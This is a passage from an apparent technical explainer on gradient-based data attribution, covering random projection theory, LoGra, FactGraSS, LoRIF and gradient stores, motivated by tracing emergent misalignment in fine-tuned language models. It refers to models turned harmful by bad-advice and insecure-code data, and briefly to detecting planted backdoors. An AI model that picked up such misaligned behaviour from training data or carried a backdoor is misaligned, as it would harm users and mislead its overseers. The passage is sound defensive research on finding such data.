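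Projecting an adapter gradient of 80 million entries to 8,192 values would require a matrix P that takes up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Park and colleagues never store P. Their GPU code generates each random coefficient when needed, multiplies it by the corresponding gradient entry and discards it. Some coefficients are generated more than once, because this is faster than reading them from memory. The code also splits the gradient into about 100 blocks, projects them in parallel and adds up the results. Park and colleagues measured this to be more than 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks and writing each block to memory.

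The coefficients come from a pseudorandom generator, so the same seed produces the same matrix. The developer has to save the seed along with the features because later queries must go through the same P. With a different seed, cosine scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, whatever the true similarities are. The developer can test for this by processing one training example again as a query. Its cosine with its stored feature should be almost exactly 1.

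Generating the matrix this way saves memory, but the multiplication can still take a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that a model with p parameters needs about 6pT operations to compute the gradient of a text with T tokens, and 2pm to project it to m values. With their settings of 2,048 tokens and 15,360 values, projecting the gradient takes 2.5 times as much computation as computing it, and the ratio is higher for shorter texts.

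Adapters largely avoid this problem. Projecting an adapter gradient from 80 million entries to 8,192 values takes about 1.3 trillion operations, compared with about 14 trillion to compute the gradient itself for a 500-token example in a 7-billion-parameter model. For full gradients, the usual solution is to build the projection from two small matrices and apply it during the backward pass, as the next section explains.

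### What TRAK achieved in 2023

The table gives the linear datamodeling scores from the original experiments, with the number of models trained in parentheses. TracIn adds up dot products over checkpoints. Datamodels are linear regressions that predict a model's output from which examples were in its training set, and fitting them requires training thousands of models.

| Task and model | Values kept by TRAK | TRAK | TracIn | Datamodels |
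|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-9 | 4,000 | 0.20 (5) | 0.06 (100) | 0.16 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 20,000 | 0.27 (20) | 0.06 (20) | 0.20 (5,000) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 15,000 | 0.19 (100) | 0.01 (1) | 0.14 (30,000) |
| Question answering, BERT | 4,000 | 0.42 (10) | 0.08 (1) | 0.34 (20,000) |

TRAK was more accurate than TracIn on every task and matched or beat datamodels that needed at least 200 times as many trained models. Datamodels can overtake TRAK with still more models. All these networks are tiny by current standards, and only BERT processes language.

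Park and colleagues also tried TRAK on mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on short texts containing facts. Retraining without the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the corresponding questions by 34%, compared with 12% when they removed the texts that state the facts. This suggests that a model can learn a fact from texts that don't state it.

Much of TRAK's accuracy comes from averaging over models. When classifying cats and dogs, a single model gave an LDS of 0.096, about half the score from five models. Checkpoints can replace some of the extra training runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs reached an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Repeating a small adapter fine-tune a few times is practical and may be worthwhile, because Paulo and colleagues found correlations of only 0.75 to 0.85 between the influence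 scores of models that differed in their random seed.

### Why more dimensions sometimes made scores worse

Park and colleagues found that the LDS on the cat and dog images rose with the projection dimension up to a point, then fell, even though projecting to more dimensions preserves inner products better. They suggested that projecting to fewer dimensions regularizes the scores, which keeps them from depending too heavily on noise.

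Two years later, Wang and colleagues varied the damping and the dimension together and found that the effect of dimension depends on the damping. With little damping, TRAK performed badly at 8,192 dimensions, but once they tuned the damping, the larger dimension gave better scores. In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which tests attribution methods on image generators, accuracy also depended strongly on the damping but hardly differed between 4,096 and 32,768 dimensions.

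This happens because the score contains the inverse of a projected matrix. Researchers usually justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projecting to a modest number of dimensions approximately preserves the distances among a fixed set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that this guarantee does not extend to the inverse.

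Projection can preserve the inner product of two gradients but greatly change their influence score, as an example with two parameters shows. Let the curvature matrix H have 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the query and training gradients both be (0, 1). Projecting to one dimension with P = (1, 1) leaves their inner product at 1. The undamped influence score is 1/0.01 = 100 before projection. Afterwards, the curvature is PHPᵀ = 1.01 and the score is 1/1.01 = 0.99. The score falls because projection mixes the flat direction with the steep one, which dominates the projected curvature. With a damping of 10, the scores would be 0.100 before projection and 0.091 after.

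### The rank barrier and the effective dimension

Hu and colleagues prove that without damping, a projection preserves the influence scores of all gradients in the range of H only if no two of those gradients have the same projection. This requires m to be at least the rank of H. With fewer dimensions, P sends some direction in the range to zero, and a gradient along that direction loses its entire score, so the relative error cannot be bounded.

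When H is the average of the outer products of the training gradients, its rank is usually close to the number of training examples. Preserving the undamped scores exactly, apart from rounding, would therefore take almost a million dimensions for a dataset the size of Tulu 3. Paulo and colleagues fine-tune their models on only 5,900 bad-advice examples, so 8,192 dimensions would be enough.

But even exact undamped scores can be useless. If the training gradients are linearly independent, the undamped influence of any training example on any other is zero, however similar the two are. TRAK's best result in the table also suggests that preserving undamped scores should not be the goal. The BERT model had 50,000 training examples, and TRAK kept only 4,000 values for each, probably far below the rank.

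With damping, the requirement depends on the effective dimension. If the eigenvalues of H are h₁, h₂ and so on, it is

d(λ) = Σ_j h_j / (h_j + λ)

An eigenvalue much larger than the damping λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing. The effective dimension is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds the damping. For eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a damping of 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 2.5, half the rank. Lowering the damping to 0.01 raises the effective dimension to 4.4.

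Hu and colleagues prove that a projection with

m ≥ constant × (d(λ) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

keeps the error of every score below ε √(s(q) s(g)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Here s(g) = gᵀH⁻¹g is the undamped influence of a gradient on itself, with a pseudoinverse if H has no inverse. The bound covers all gradients in the range of H at once. It depends on the effective dimension because damping hides mistakes in flat directions. If an eigenvalue is 0.001 and the damping is 1, even a doubling of the eigenvalue by the projection changes the sum only from 1.001 to 1.002. They also show that for Gaussian projections there are curvature matrices on which a much smaller m fails, so no better general rule based on d(λ) is possible.

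The guarantee is weakest for small groups of unusual examples, such as a little harmful data in a large mixture. Suppose that 6,000 examples in a mixture the size of Tulu 3 have unit gradients along a direction that no other example uses. The eigenvalue for that direction is about 0.006, the group's share of the data. Each of these gradients has a self-influence of about 157 without damping and 9.4 with a damping of 0.1. Even with ε at 0.01, the bound allows an error of 1.6, which is a sixth of the damped score. Because m grows with 1/ε², reaching that ε could require an m thousands of times the effective dimension. The bound is for the worst case, and the typical error should be much smaller.

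### Queries unlike the training data

The bound assumes that the query gradient lies in the range of H, the space spanned by the training gradients. The gradient of a query about a new kind of behavior may lie partly outside it. Such a gradient is the sum of a part inside the range and a part q⊥ that is orthogonal to every training gradient. Without projection, q⊥ has no effect on any influence score. After projection, it is no longer orthogonal to the training features, so it contributes to every score. Hu and colleagues call this leakage.

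In the smallest example, H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, the training gradient is (1, 0) and the query is (0, 1). The true score is zero for any damping. With P = (1, 1) and a damping of 0.1, the projected score is 1/1.1 = 0.91, the same score that a query identical to the training gradient would get.

With enough dimensions, the leakage is at most

ε ‖g‖ ‖q⊥‖ (1/λ + 2‖H‖/λ²)

where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue. Weak damping makes this much worse. If ‖H‖ is 1, reducing the damping from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor in parentheses from 210 to 20,100. The bound also requires m to grow with the rank of H, so keeping enough dimensions for the effective dimension does not guarantee low leakage. Extra queries are less of a problem, because covering k of them adds at most a term in log k to the required dimension.

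Emergent misalignment involves queries of this kind. A developer might fine-tune a model on bad career advice and then ask what it would do as ruler of the world. Paulo and colleagues divide their test questions into everyday advice, safety, and persona and worldview. They find that the persona and worldview questions lie furthest from the training data, so the gradients of the answers may have a large part outside the training range. The problem remains without curvature, because the 1/√m error of a cosine score grows with the whole length of the query, including q⊥. However, Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one type of question worked reasonably well for the others, so leakage did not obscure the signal in their experiments.

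For a small dataset, the developer can estimate how much of the query lies inside the range by fitting the projected query as a linear combination of the n training features and measuring the share of its squared length that the fit explains. A query entirely outside the range would still reach about n/m by chance. With 5,900 examples and 57,344 values, that is 10%, so an explained share of 40% would mean that about a third of the query's squared length lies inside the range. This calculation assumes that the gradients are not dominated by a few modules and that m is well above n, because otherwise the training features span the whole projected space and the fit is always perfect.

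### Choosing the damping and then the dimension

Since the required dimension depends on the damping, Hu and colleagues recommend choosing the damping first:

1. Compute features with a large m. On a small validation set, try a range of damping values and keep the one that gives the best result on the measure that matters, such as the LDS.
2. Compute the effective dimension at that damping, and make m at least C times as large. In their experiments, values of C between 10 and 100 were sufficient.

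The order matters because the damping that is easiest to approximate is usually not the most useful. As λ grows, the projected scores get closer to the unprojected ones, but both approach plain dot products and lose the curvature information. In their experiments, the LDS was typically highest at an intermediate damping.

The damping can considerably change how much storage each example needs. Take 5,000 eigenvalues that fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With a damping of one ten-thousandth, the effective dimension is about 155, and the rule requires 1,550 to 15,500 values per example. With a damping of one millionth, the effective dimension is about 1,370, and the rule requires 13,700 to 137,000 values per example.

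The developer estimates the eigenvalues from ΦᵀΦ/n, the average outer product of the projected training features. The resulting effective dimension cannot exceed m, so an estimate close to m means that the projection is too short to measure the true value. The pilot sample should contain many more examples than the expected effective dimension, since its size also limits the estimate. With a Gaussian projection, the developer can try smaller dimensions by keeping only the first entries of each feature vector and rescaling them, which requires no new gradients.

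The first step is difficult for large models because measuring the LDS requires retraining. Wang and colleagues offer a substitute that uses only the trained model. For each query, they compute

ξ(λ) = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃), with t_k = qᵀ(H + λI)⁻ᵏ H q

and choose the damping at which the average of ξ over the queries is closest to 0.5. With projected features, the projected query and curvature matrix replace q and H. Consider again the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and a query whose squared components are proportional to them. ξ is 0.20 at a damping of 0.1, 0.42 at 1, 0.53 at 2 and 0.77 at 10, so among these four values the rule selects 2.

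In their tests on small image classifiers and a music model, this choice generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, often close to the best. Setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues was less reliable. However, the mathematical argument behind ξ assumes that queries resemble the training data, and the threshold of 0.5 was chosen empirically. For misalignment queries, the developer can check the result against the damping that best separates the harmful and harmless examples in the pilot study.

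The evidence for the range of C is also narrow. Hu and colleagues tested a logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, and a ResNet-9 on two classes of photographs. Each model had 5,000 training examples, and the 500 test images came from the same source as the training data. The error began to fall once m was about as large as the effective dimension, but queries so similar to the training data are a mild test of leakage. The experiments included no language models, and the theory does not cover the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC.

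Their theory compares projected scores with unprojected ones but does not establish how well either predicts the effect of retraining. They cite recent evidence that low-curvature directions may matter for that prediction. If so, a developer who uses strong damping to save storage would lose accuracy that projecting to more dimensions could not restore.

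## Projecting during the backward pass

Projecting the finished gradient of a full weight matrix wastes memory and computation. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so it holds only one gradient the size of the model. Projecting each example separately requires a full gradient per example, and the random projection matrix is even larger. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to 4,096 dimensions takes a matrix of about 128 terabytes. TRAK generates the matrix as it goes instead of storing it, but it still needs the finished gradient and performs every multiplication.

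LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids both problems by projecting the gradient's two factors before the backward pass multiplies them.

### Projecting inputs and output gradients separately

The gradient of a linear layer is a sum of outer products, one per token:

G = Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ

The backward pass has each token's input x_t and output gradient δ_t before it forms any weight gradient. LoGra multiplies each of them by a small matrix first:

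P_out G P_inᵀ = Σ_t (P_out δ_t)(P_in x_t)ᵀ

Projecting the input and output gradient before multiplying them gives the same result as projecting the full gradient. For example, if a single token has input (1, 2) and output gradient (3, 1), its full gradient has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). With P_in = (1, −1) and P_out = (1, 1), projecting the full gradient from both sides gives −4. Projecting first gives −1 for the input and 4 for the output gradient, and their product is also −4.

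The order greatly affects the computing resources required. The table compares the two routes for a 500-token example and a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, with 64 dimensions on each side.

| | Dense projection of the finished gradient | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient formed | 16.8 million values | 4,096 values |
| Values kept | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Entries in the random matrices | 69 billion | 524,288 |
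| Multiplications | 77 billion | 264 million |

Passing the example forward and backward through this layer takes about 17 billion multiplications, and LoGra adds only 1.6% to that. It also avoids the 8.4 billion multiplications needed to form the full weight gradient.

At 4,096 values per matrix, the 224 matrices of a model shaped like Llama 2 7B give 917,504 values per example, over a hundred times as many as LESS keeps. Smaller projections are common. Reddy and colleagues use 32 dimensions on each side, and 16 on each side would give the 256 values per module that Paulo and colleagues keep.

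### The projection as an added module

Choe and colleagues implement the projection by adding three small matrices to each layer:

y = Wx + P_outᵀ M P_in x

M is a 64 by 64 matrix of zeros, so the model's outputs do not change. The gradient of the loss with respect to M is exactly the projected gradient, and the developer can get it from any standard deep learning framework by computing the gradient for M alone.

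The module looks like a LoRA adapter with an extra matrix in the middle, but P_in, P_out and M all stay fixed, whereas training changes both matrices of an adapter. A new adapter has zeros in one of its outer matrices, which makes half of its gradient's entries zero. LoGra avoids this by putting the zeros in the middle matrix. Its gradient is a compressed gradient of W itself, not of an adapter's weights, so LoGra works for models whose developers trained all the weights, including in pretraining.

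If the developer fine-tuned the model with an adapter, W stayed frozen, so the gradients to project are those of the adapter's two linear layers, A and B. In a rank-32 adapter, one side of each gradient has only 32 entries, so only the other side needs projecting. Projecting that side to 64 dimensions leaves 4,096 values across the two gradients.

Two details of ordinary training code can spoil the features without causing an error. If the loss is an average over all tokens in a batch, the length of each gradient depends on the other examples in the batch, which affects dot products but not cosine scores. If the code packs several short examples into one sequence, the sum over tokens mixes their gradients. A simple test is to compute the gradients of a few examples one at a time, project each from both sides, and compare the results with the stored features. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) ran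 a similar test on code that records gradients during training and found a cosine of 1.000000 for every example in the batch.

### Random or data-based matrices

The developer can choose the two matrices at random or derive them from the data. To derive them, Choe and colleagues compute the covariance of a layer's inputs and the covariance of its output gradients, then use the leading eigenvectors of each as the rows of P_in and P_out, respectively. They reason that damping already shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions, so a projection can drop those directions and use its dimensions for the rest.

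This gave better scores than random matrices for two image classifiers but worse scores for GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that their curvature approximation suits transformers poorly, and they used random matrices for their large models. Nautival compared the two on a small transformer and also found random matrices slightly better, with an LDS of 0.639 against 0.629 after tuning the damping. The gap was larger without tuning, at 0.633 against 0.593.

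The data-based option also needs an extra pass over the data to compute the covariances. Nautival used LogIX, the software that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra, to record gradients while fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. LogIX added 148% to the training time with data-based matrices and 10.7% with random ones.

Emergent misalignment gives another reason to prefer random matrices. If harmful examples are a small part of a large mixture, the directions that appear only in their gradients may not be among the 64 leading ones and would then be missing from every feature. Random matrices add noise to all directions but do not systematically favor the common ones.

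### Speed, memory and accuracy

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, using one A100 GPU. A pair is one training example scored against one query.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, tokens per second | 1,740 and 419 (two phases) | 4,696 |
| Scoring with 4 queries at a time, pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Scoring with 256 queries at a time, pairs per second | not feasible | 79,000 |
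| GPU memory during scoring | 75 GB | 14 to 15 GB |

They report a speedup of almost 6,500 times by comparing the 79,000 pairs with the 12.2. With four queries for both methods, the speedup is about 130 times. The rest comes from comparing many queries with each batch of stored features, so a developer with only a few queries should expect a speedup closer to 130 times.

Preparing features for a billion tokens at LoGra's speed takes about 59 GPU-hours. LoGra's figures are from 2024, and newer software is faster. *dattri-LLM* compares several libraries on four H200 GPUs, using sequences of 512 tokens and 64 dimensions per side. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with K-FAC (EK-FAC without the re-estimated eigenvalues), LogIX processed 33 sequences per second and dattri-LLM processed 92. At those rates, a dataset the size of Tulu 3 would take about eight hours with LogIX and under three with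 dattri-LLM.

Choe and colleagues tested accuracy by retraining an image classifier on clothing photographs, another on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They measured the LDS and how much the model's output changed after they removed the highest-ranked examples. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than plain dot products and comparing internal representations. It also beat TRAK on the image tasks, where they gave TRAK only one trained model. These tests used 128 dimensions per side, twice as many as in the experiments with large models.

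For the large models, the only check was whether the top-ranked texts resembled the model's output. They often did for Llama 3 8B and GPT2-XL, but often did not for Pythia 1.4B. For example, Pythia's top match for an answer about having robots in every home was a news report on the sentencing in a murder case. The score may still have been right, since the billion tokens may have contained nothing more relevant. The evidence for LoGra's accuracy therefore comes from small models.

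A developer who has not yet fine-tuned the model can avoid the separate pass by saving projected gradients during training. Nautival's code does this with 8 dimensions per side and increases training time by 2.6% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 11.3% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. On the small transformer, its LDS matched that of LogIX with random matrices, within the margin of error. However, examples early in the run get their gradients from a model that does not yet show the behavior, which is a drawback for tracing misalignment.

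Nautival also tried to detect planted backdoors and wrong labels. Gradient attribution did no better than two much simpler signals, the length of the gradient and the similarity of internal representations. Work that uses gradient features to find harmful examples should therefore include both as baselines.

### The statistical price

LoGra's two-sided projection can be less accurate than a dense one that keeps the same number of values. In the simplest case, with a single layer and two examples of one token each, the cosine between the examples' gradients is the cosine between their inputs multiplied by the cosine between their output gradients. LoGra in effect estimates these two cosines separately, each with an error of about 1/√64, or 0.125, and multiplies the estimates.

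If both the inputs and the output gradients are unrelated, both estimates are close to zero, and the error of their product is only 1/64, or 0.016, the same as for a dense projection to 4,096 values. But if the inputs are identical and only the output gradients are unrelated, the first estimate is close to 1, so the product keeps nearly all of the second estimate's error. The error is then about 0.127, eight times that of the dense projection.

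This case is realistic because the activations of language models often share a large component. Averaged over 224 equally important layers, the error would be 0.0085, compared with 0.001 for dense projections. A true cosine of 0.02 would be 2.4 standard deviations above the noise instead of 19. Real examples have many tokens and usually fall between the two cases.

In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection*, Hu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores with damped curvature, assuming that the curvature matrix is a Kronecker product, as in K-FAC. To keep the error below ε, each side of the projection needs a number of dimensions proportional to 1/ε² and to that side's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds the damping. The number of values kept is the product of the two sides' dimensions, so it grows with 1/ε⁴, compared with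 1/ε² for a dense projection. They point out that this faster growth is inherent to the factored projection, because each of its two matrices has to be accurate by itself.

Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many dimensions on each side and sixteen times as many values per layer. Starting from 64 dimensions per side, that means 256 dimensions and 65,536 values. Without damping, preserving the scores exactly requires each side to have as many dimensions as the rank of its covariance, so a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with full-rank covariances can't be compressed at all.

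More dimensions also make the curvature correction harder. Choe and colleagues compute the full curvature matrix of the projected features. With 65,536 values per layer, that matrix has 4.3 billion entries. Nautival avoids this by applying K-FAC to the projected vectors. It accumulates one small covariance matrix for the projected inputs and one for the projected output gradients, in the same pass that saves the features. At 256 dimensions per side, the two matrices would have 131,072 entries in total. On the small transformer, this correction raised the LDS from 0.586 to 0.641.

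One test for projection error compares scores from two halves of the values. With a two-sided projection, the upper and lower halves of the 64 by 64 feature use the same P_in, so their estimates are not independent and the test would underestimate the error. The developer should instead compare the upper left and lower right 32 by 32 blocks, which use different rows of both projection matrices.

### GraSS and FactGraSS

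Even LoGra's small matrix multiplications take noticeable time. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GRASS*, replace most of them with simply reading some of the entries. Their method, GraSS, has two steps:

1. Keep a small subset of the gradient's entries and ignore the others. The subset can be random, or an optimization can choose it so that dot products between the shortened gradients correlate with those between the full ones.
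2. Add each remaining entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen position in a shorter vector.

The second step is a sparse random projection with one nonzero entry per column. Its running time depends on the number of input entries, not the number of output dimensions, so keeping more dimensions requires no extra computation.

FactGraSS, the version of GraSS for linear layers, doesn't need a finished gradient to select from, as GraSS does. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 and a target of 4,096 values, it picks 128 positions of the input and 128 of the output gradient. Multiplying these gives a gradient of 128 by 128, or 16,384 values, and the sparse projection shortens it to 4,096. Sparse projections run slowly on GPUs when the vectors are this short, so FactGraSS avoids the seemingly simpler method of replacing LoGra's two matrices with sparse ones.

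Hu, Melkonian and colleagues compared these options on GPT-2 by retraining it on 50 subsets of Wikipedia text. The table gives the LDS for two feature sizes and the compression time for the larger size.

| Method | LDS, 256 values per layer | LDS, 4,096 values per layer | Time, 4,096 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |
| Sparse projection on each side | 0.124 | 0.239 | 136.5 s |
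| Random selection only | 0.103 | 0.239 | 5.6 s |
| FactGraSS with random selection | 0.113 | 0.236 | 6.3 s |

At 4,096 values, the methods were about equally accurate, and FactGraSS compressed 3.5 times as fast as LoGra. The number of values mattered much more than the type of projection.

Compression is only part of the work, however. On Llama 3.1 8B, FactGraSS compressed 73,811 tokens per second, compared with 26,863 for LoGra, but the whole process of computing and saving the features sped up by only 18%, from 7,367 tokens per second to 8,681. These figures imply that compression takes about 27% of LoGra's total time, so even instant compression would make the whole process only about 38% faster. Compression's share of the time is far larger than its share of the multiplications, probably because small multiplications use a GPU inefficiently.

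That modest gain comes with a risk for tracing misalignment. In the example above, FactGraSS reads one in 1,024 of the layer's gradient entries. If the match between a harmful example and the query depends on a single output position, the random selection has a 1 in 32 chance of including it. The success of random selection on GPT-2 suggests that the useful signal was spread widely in that model, but this is not true of every model. On a music transformer, with 8,192 values, random selection reached an LDS of 0.147 and GraSS reached 0.341, compared with 0.401 for a fast version of dense projection. GraSS took 2.7 seconds, compared with 270 for the dense projection. GraSS therefore saves a lot of time on full gradients, but on a linear layer LoGra is already fast enough that the extra risk is hard to justify.

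Selecting entries has one advantage over mixing them. Converting a gradient into an Adam update, as LESS does, requires the original entries, which LoGra's features no longer contain. *dattri-LLM* notes that random selection leaves the selected entries unchanged, so the developer can convert only those and save the result.

### Inner products without forming gradients

The same structure allows a developer to compute the exact dot product of two gradients without forming or projecting either one. For two examples with gradients G₁ and G₂ in the same layer,

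⟨G₁, G₂⟩ = Σ_t Σ_s (x_t · x′_s)(δ_t · δ′_s)

where the plain vectors belong to the first example and the primed ones to the second. The sum covers every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text length.

Chen and colleagues work out when this saves computation. For two examples of T tokens, the sum takes about T²(n_in + n_out) multiplications, where n_in and n_out are the layer's input and output sizes. Once the gradients exist, their dot product takes n_in × n_out. The two are equal at

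T = √(n_in n_out / (n_in + n_out))

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the crossover is at about 45 tokens. At 20 tokens, the sum takes a fifth of the work of forming the gradient, but at 500 tokens it takes 122 times as much. For one matrix of a rank-8 adapter, the crossover is at about 3 tokens, because its gradient has only 32,768 entries. Nearly every fine-tuning example is longer than that, so forming the gradients of small adapters almost always takes less work.

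The formula leaves out the work of forming the gradients, which is reasonable when each gradient is used in many comparisons. For a single comparison, that work makes up most of the computation. Forming two gradients of the full layer takes 2T × 16.8 million multiplications, and avoiding it takes less computation up to about 4,096 tokens. *dattri-LLM* therefore estimates the computation both routes need for every layer and operation, and uses the one that needs less.

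The crossover for memory is different. Storing the inputs and output gradients takes T(n_in + n_out) values, which is less than the full gradient for texts of up to 2,048 tokens in this layer. After projection to 64 dimensions per side, the limit falls to 32 tokens, so saving the small projected matrix takes less memory for most examples. *LoRIF* (Li et al.) compresses that matrix further by storing it as low-rank factors.

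Computing dot products this way is too slow for comparing a large dataset with many queries, but the exact values are useful for checking a projection. The developer can compute the exact dot products in each layer for a few hundred pairs of training examples and queries, then compare them with the dot products of the projected features. The sum can also show which tokens of a training example account for its score. For an insecure-code example, this would show whether the match with a harmful answer comes from the vulnerable line or from the ordinary code around it.

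## Storing features once and querying them many times

Comparing gradient features takes far less time than computing them, so a developer can save them in a gradient store and search it for every new query. The alternative is streaming, in which the developer chooses the queries first, scores each training gradient as soon as the backward pass produces it, and keeps only the score. Streaming needs hardly any disk space, so the gradients can stay uncompressed, but every new query requires another pass over the data.

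### Two modes of one library

Bergson, the attribution library by Quirke and colleagues, offers both designs. Its build command writes a gradient feature to disk for each example in a dataset, with a separate entry for each module. Its query command then finds the most and least influential examples for a new query. The score command is the streaming version. According to EleutherAI's *Gradient Collection*, it compares each training gradient with query gradients in memory and then discards it. Quirke and colleagues recommend a store for queries that arrive one after another, and a single pass for small sets of queries and for methods that don't compress gradients, such as EK-FAC.

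An exact search reads the whole store. Bergson can also use FAISS, a library for approximate nearest-neighbor search, which examines only the parts of the store likely to contain close matches. This helps a developer who wants to read the top ten examples, but removing the top 5% or comparing the average scores of two data sources requires a score for every example. The projected features for Tulu 3 take up only 15 GB, so a full scan is fast enough anyway.

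A store is only reusable if it contains what later methods need. *dattri-LLM* can apply saved gradients to new queries and other attribution methods, provided that these need the same kind of gradient from the same checkpoint. Scaling every feature to unit length before saving it, for example, rules out dot products later unless the developer also saves the original lengths. Multiplying the features by an inverse curvature matrix before saving them fixes the damping. It is safer to save plain projected gradients and apply the inverse curvature matrix to each query, which gives the same score because

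qᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g(z) = [(H + λI)⁻¹ q] · g(z)

Streaming is limited by memory, because all the query gradients have to be available during the pass. A GPU can hold only a few full gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model. One solution is to average the gradients of all the harmful answers into a single query. Grosse and colleagues instead stored each layer's query gradient as a rank-32 approximation, which takes 1/64 of the space for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer.

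With streaming, the developer can still drop an answer or change its weight later without another pass, if they save a separate dot product per answer for each training example. This works because the dot product with a weighted sum of the answers' gradients equals the weighted sum of the separate dot products. For the 440 answers that Paulo and colleagues sampled, the saved dot products would take about 0.8 GB for all of Tulu 3. With rank-32 adapter gradients, the 440 query gradients would take about 70 GB of memory. A question added after the pass would still require a new pass.

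### How many query batches justify a store

Let P be the time needed to build the store, L the time to search it for one batch of queries, and R the time for one streaming pass. After K batches, the store has taken P + KL and streaming has taken KR. The store is faster when

K > P / (R − L)

Li and colleagues report times for OLMo-3-7B and its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples on one H200 GPU. Building their most accurate store took 72 hours, and scoring a batch of 1,000 queries took 470 seconds, or 0.13 hours. Computing the gradients took most of the building time, so a streaming pass would probably take about 67 hours. The break-even point is then 72 / (67 − 0.13), or 1.08 batches, so the store is faster from the second batch on. Ten batches would take 73 hours with the store, including building it, and 670 hours with streaming.

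Faster software hardly changes this result, because it shortens P and R by about the same factor. For example, *dattri-LLM* ran 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson for plain dot products on Qwen models. Including curvature favors the store further, because streaming then needs an extra pass beforehand to estimate the curvature matrix, while a store already contains the features for estimating it.

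K is the number of separate occasions on which a developer runs queries. A developer with 1,000 queries ready can score them all in one streaming pass, so they count as one occasion. When tracing misalignment, though, a second occasion is likely, because the first results may lead the developer to try a different set of test questions or a stricter judge. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since the OLMo store takes up 647 GiB and would cost about $15 a month at the price Choe and colleagues quote.

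The main argument for streaming is therefore accuracy. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.394 for streaming with EK-FAC and 0.343 for their best compressed store. EK-FAC took 7 hours to prepare and 20 hours to score 487 queries, while the store took about 6 hours to build and under 5 minutes to search.

A developer can combine the two by searching the store first, then streaming only the top few percent of examples through a method that uses full gradients. This would correct mistakes among the highly ranked examples but miss harmful examples that the store ranks too low.

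### LoRIF: rank-one storage

The accuracy of a store depends on how many projected dimensions it can afford. Li and colleagues designed LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) to make more of them affordable. It starts from LoGra's two-sided projection, which turns the gradient of each layer into a small matrix with d dimensions on each side. LoGra saves all d² entries. LoRIF approximates the matrix as the product of a column vector and a row vector and saves only those:

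projected gradient ≈ u vᵀ

At rank 1, LoRIF stores one pair of vectors per layer, which takes 2d values, where d is the number of dimensions per side. With d = 256, LoRIF stores 512 values for a layer with 65,536 projected entries. A higher rank c uses c pairs of vectors and takes 2cd values.

LoRIF finds the vectors u and v by power iteration. It starts with a random v, multiplies the projected gradient by v to get u, scales u to length 1, and multiplies the transposed gradient by u to get a new v. After eight rounds, u vᵀ is close to the best rank-one approximation. Li and colleagues found that this adds almost no time to computing the gradients.

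The approximation can work because the tokens of a text often contribute similar outer products to a layer's gradient. But for OLMo-3-7B, a rank-one approximation keeps only 39% of the squared length of the projected gradients in attention layers and 31% in feed-forward layers. For Apertus-70B, a larger open model, it keeps 74% and 55%.

This loss can still be worth accepting because the same storage allows a much larger projection. Halving the error of a two-sided projection can take four times as many dimensions on each side, which multiplies exact storage by sixteen but rank-one storage by only four. Raising the rank improves the approximation of each projected matrix but doesn't reduce the projection error. Li and colleagues gained more accuracy by quadrupling the number of projected entries, which doubles rank-one storage, than by quadrupling the rank, which quadruples storage.

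They advise choosing the largest feasible projection, keeping the rank as low as possible, and raising the rank only if the scores are still too inaccurate and the projection can't grow.

Rank-one storage can discard the part of a gradient needed to trace misalignment. Suppose an insecure-code example has a projected gradient with two orthogonal parts in some layer, one of size 3 from the ordinary code and one of size 1 from the vulnerable line. The rank-one version keeps the first part, which makes up 90% of the squared length, and drops the second. The example would then get a score of zero from this layer for a query that matches only the vulnerable line. A developer can check for this by scoring known harmful examples with and without the approximation.

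### LoRIF: curvature from a few directions

A larger projection makes the curvature matrix much larger. In the largest projection that Li and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, one feed-forward layer has 192 by 768, or 147,456, dimensions. Its curvature matrix would have 21.7 billion entries and take up 87 GB at four bytes per entry, and it would still need to be inverted.

LoRIF avoids forming this matrix. Li and colleagues stack the training features of a layer as the rows of a matrix and compute a truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the r directions v₁, …, v_r along which the training gradients are largest, with their singular values σ₁, …, σ_r. The curvature along direction j is σ_j², and LoRIF treats all other directions as flat. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, then gives the score directly:

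score(z) = (1/λ) [ q · g(z) − Σ_j (σ_j² / (σ_j² + λ)) (v_j · q)(v_j · g(z)) ]

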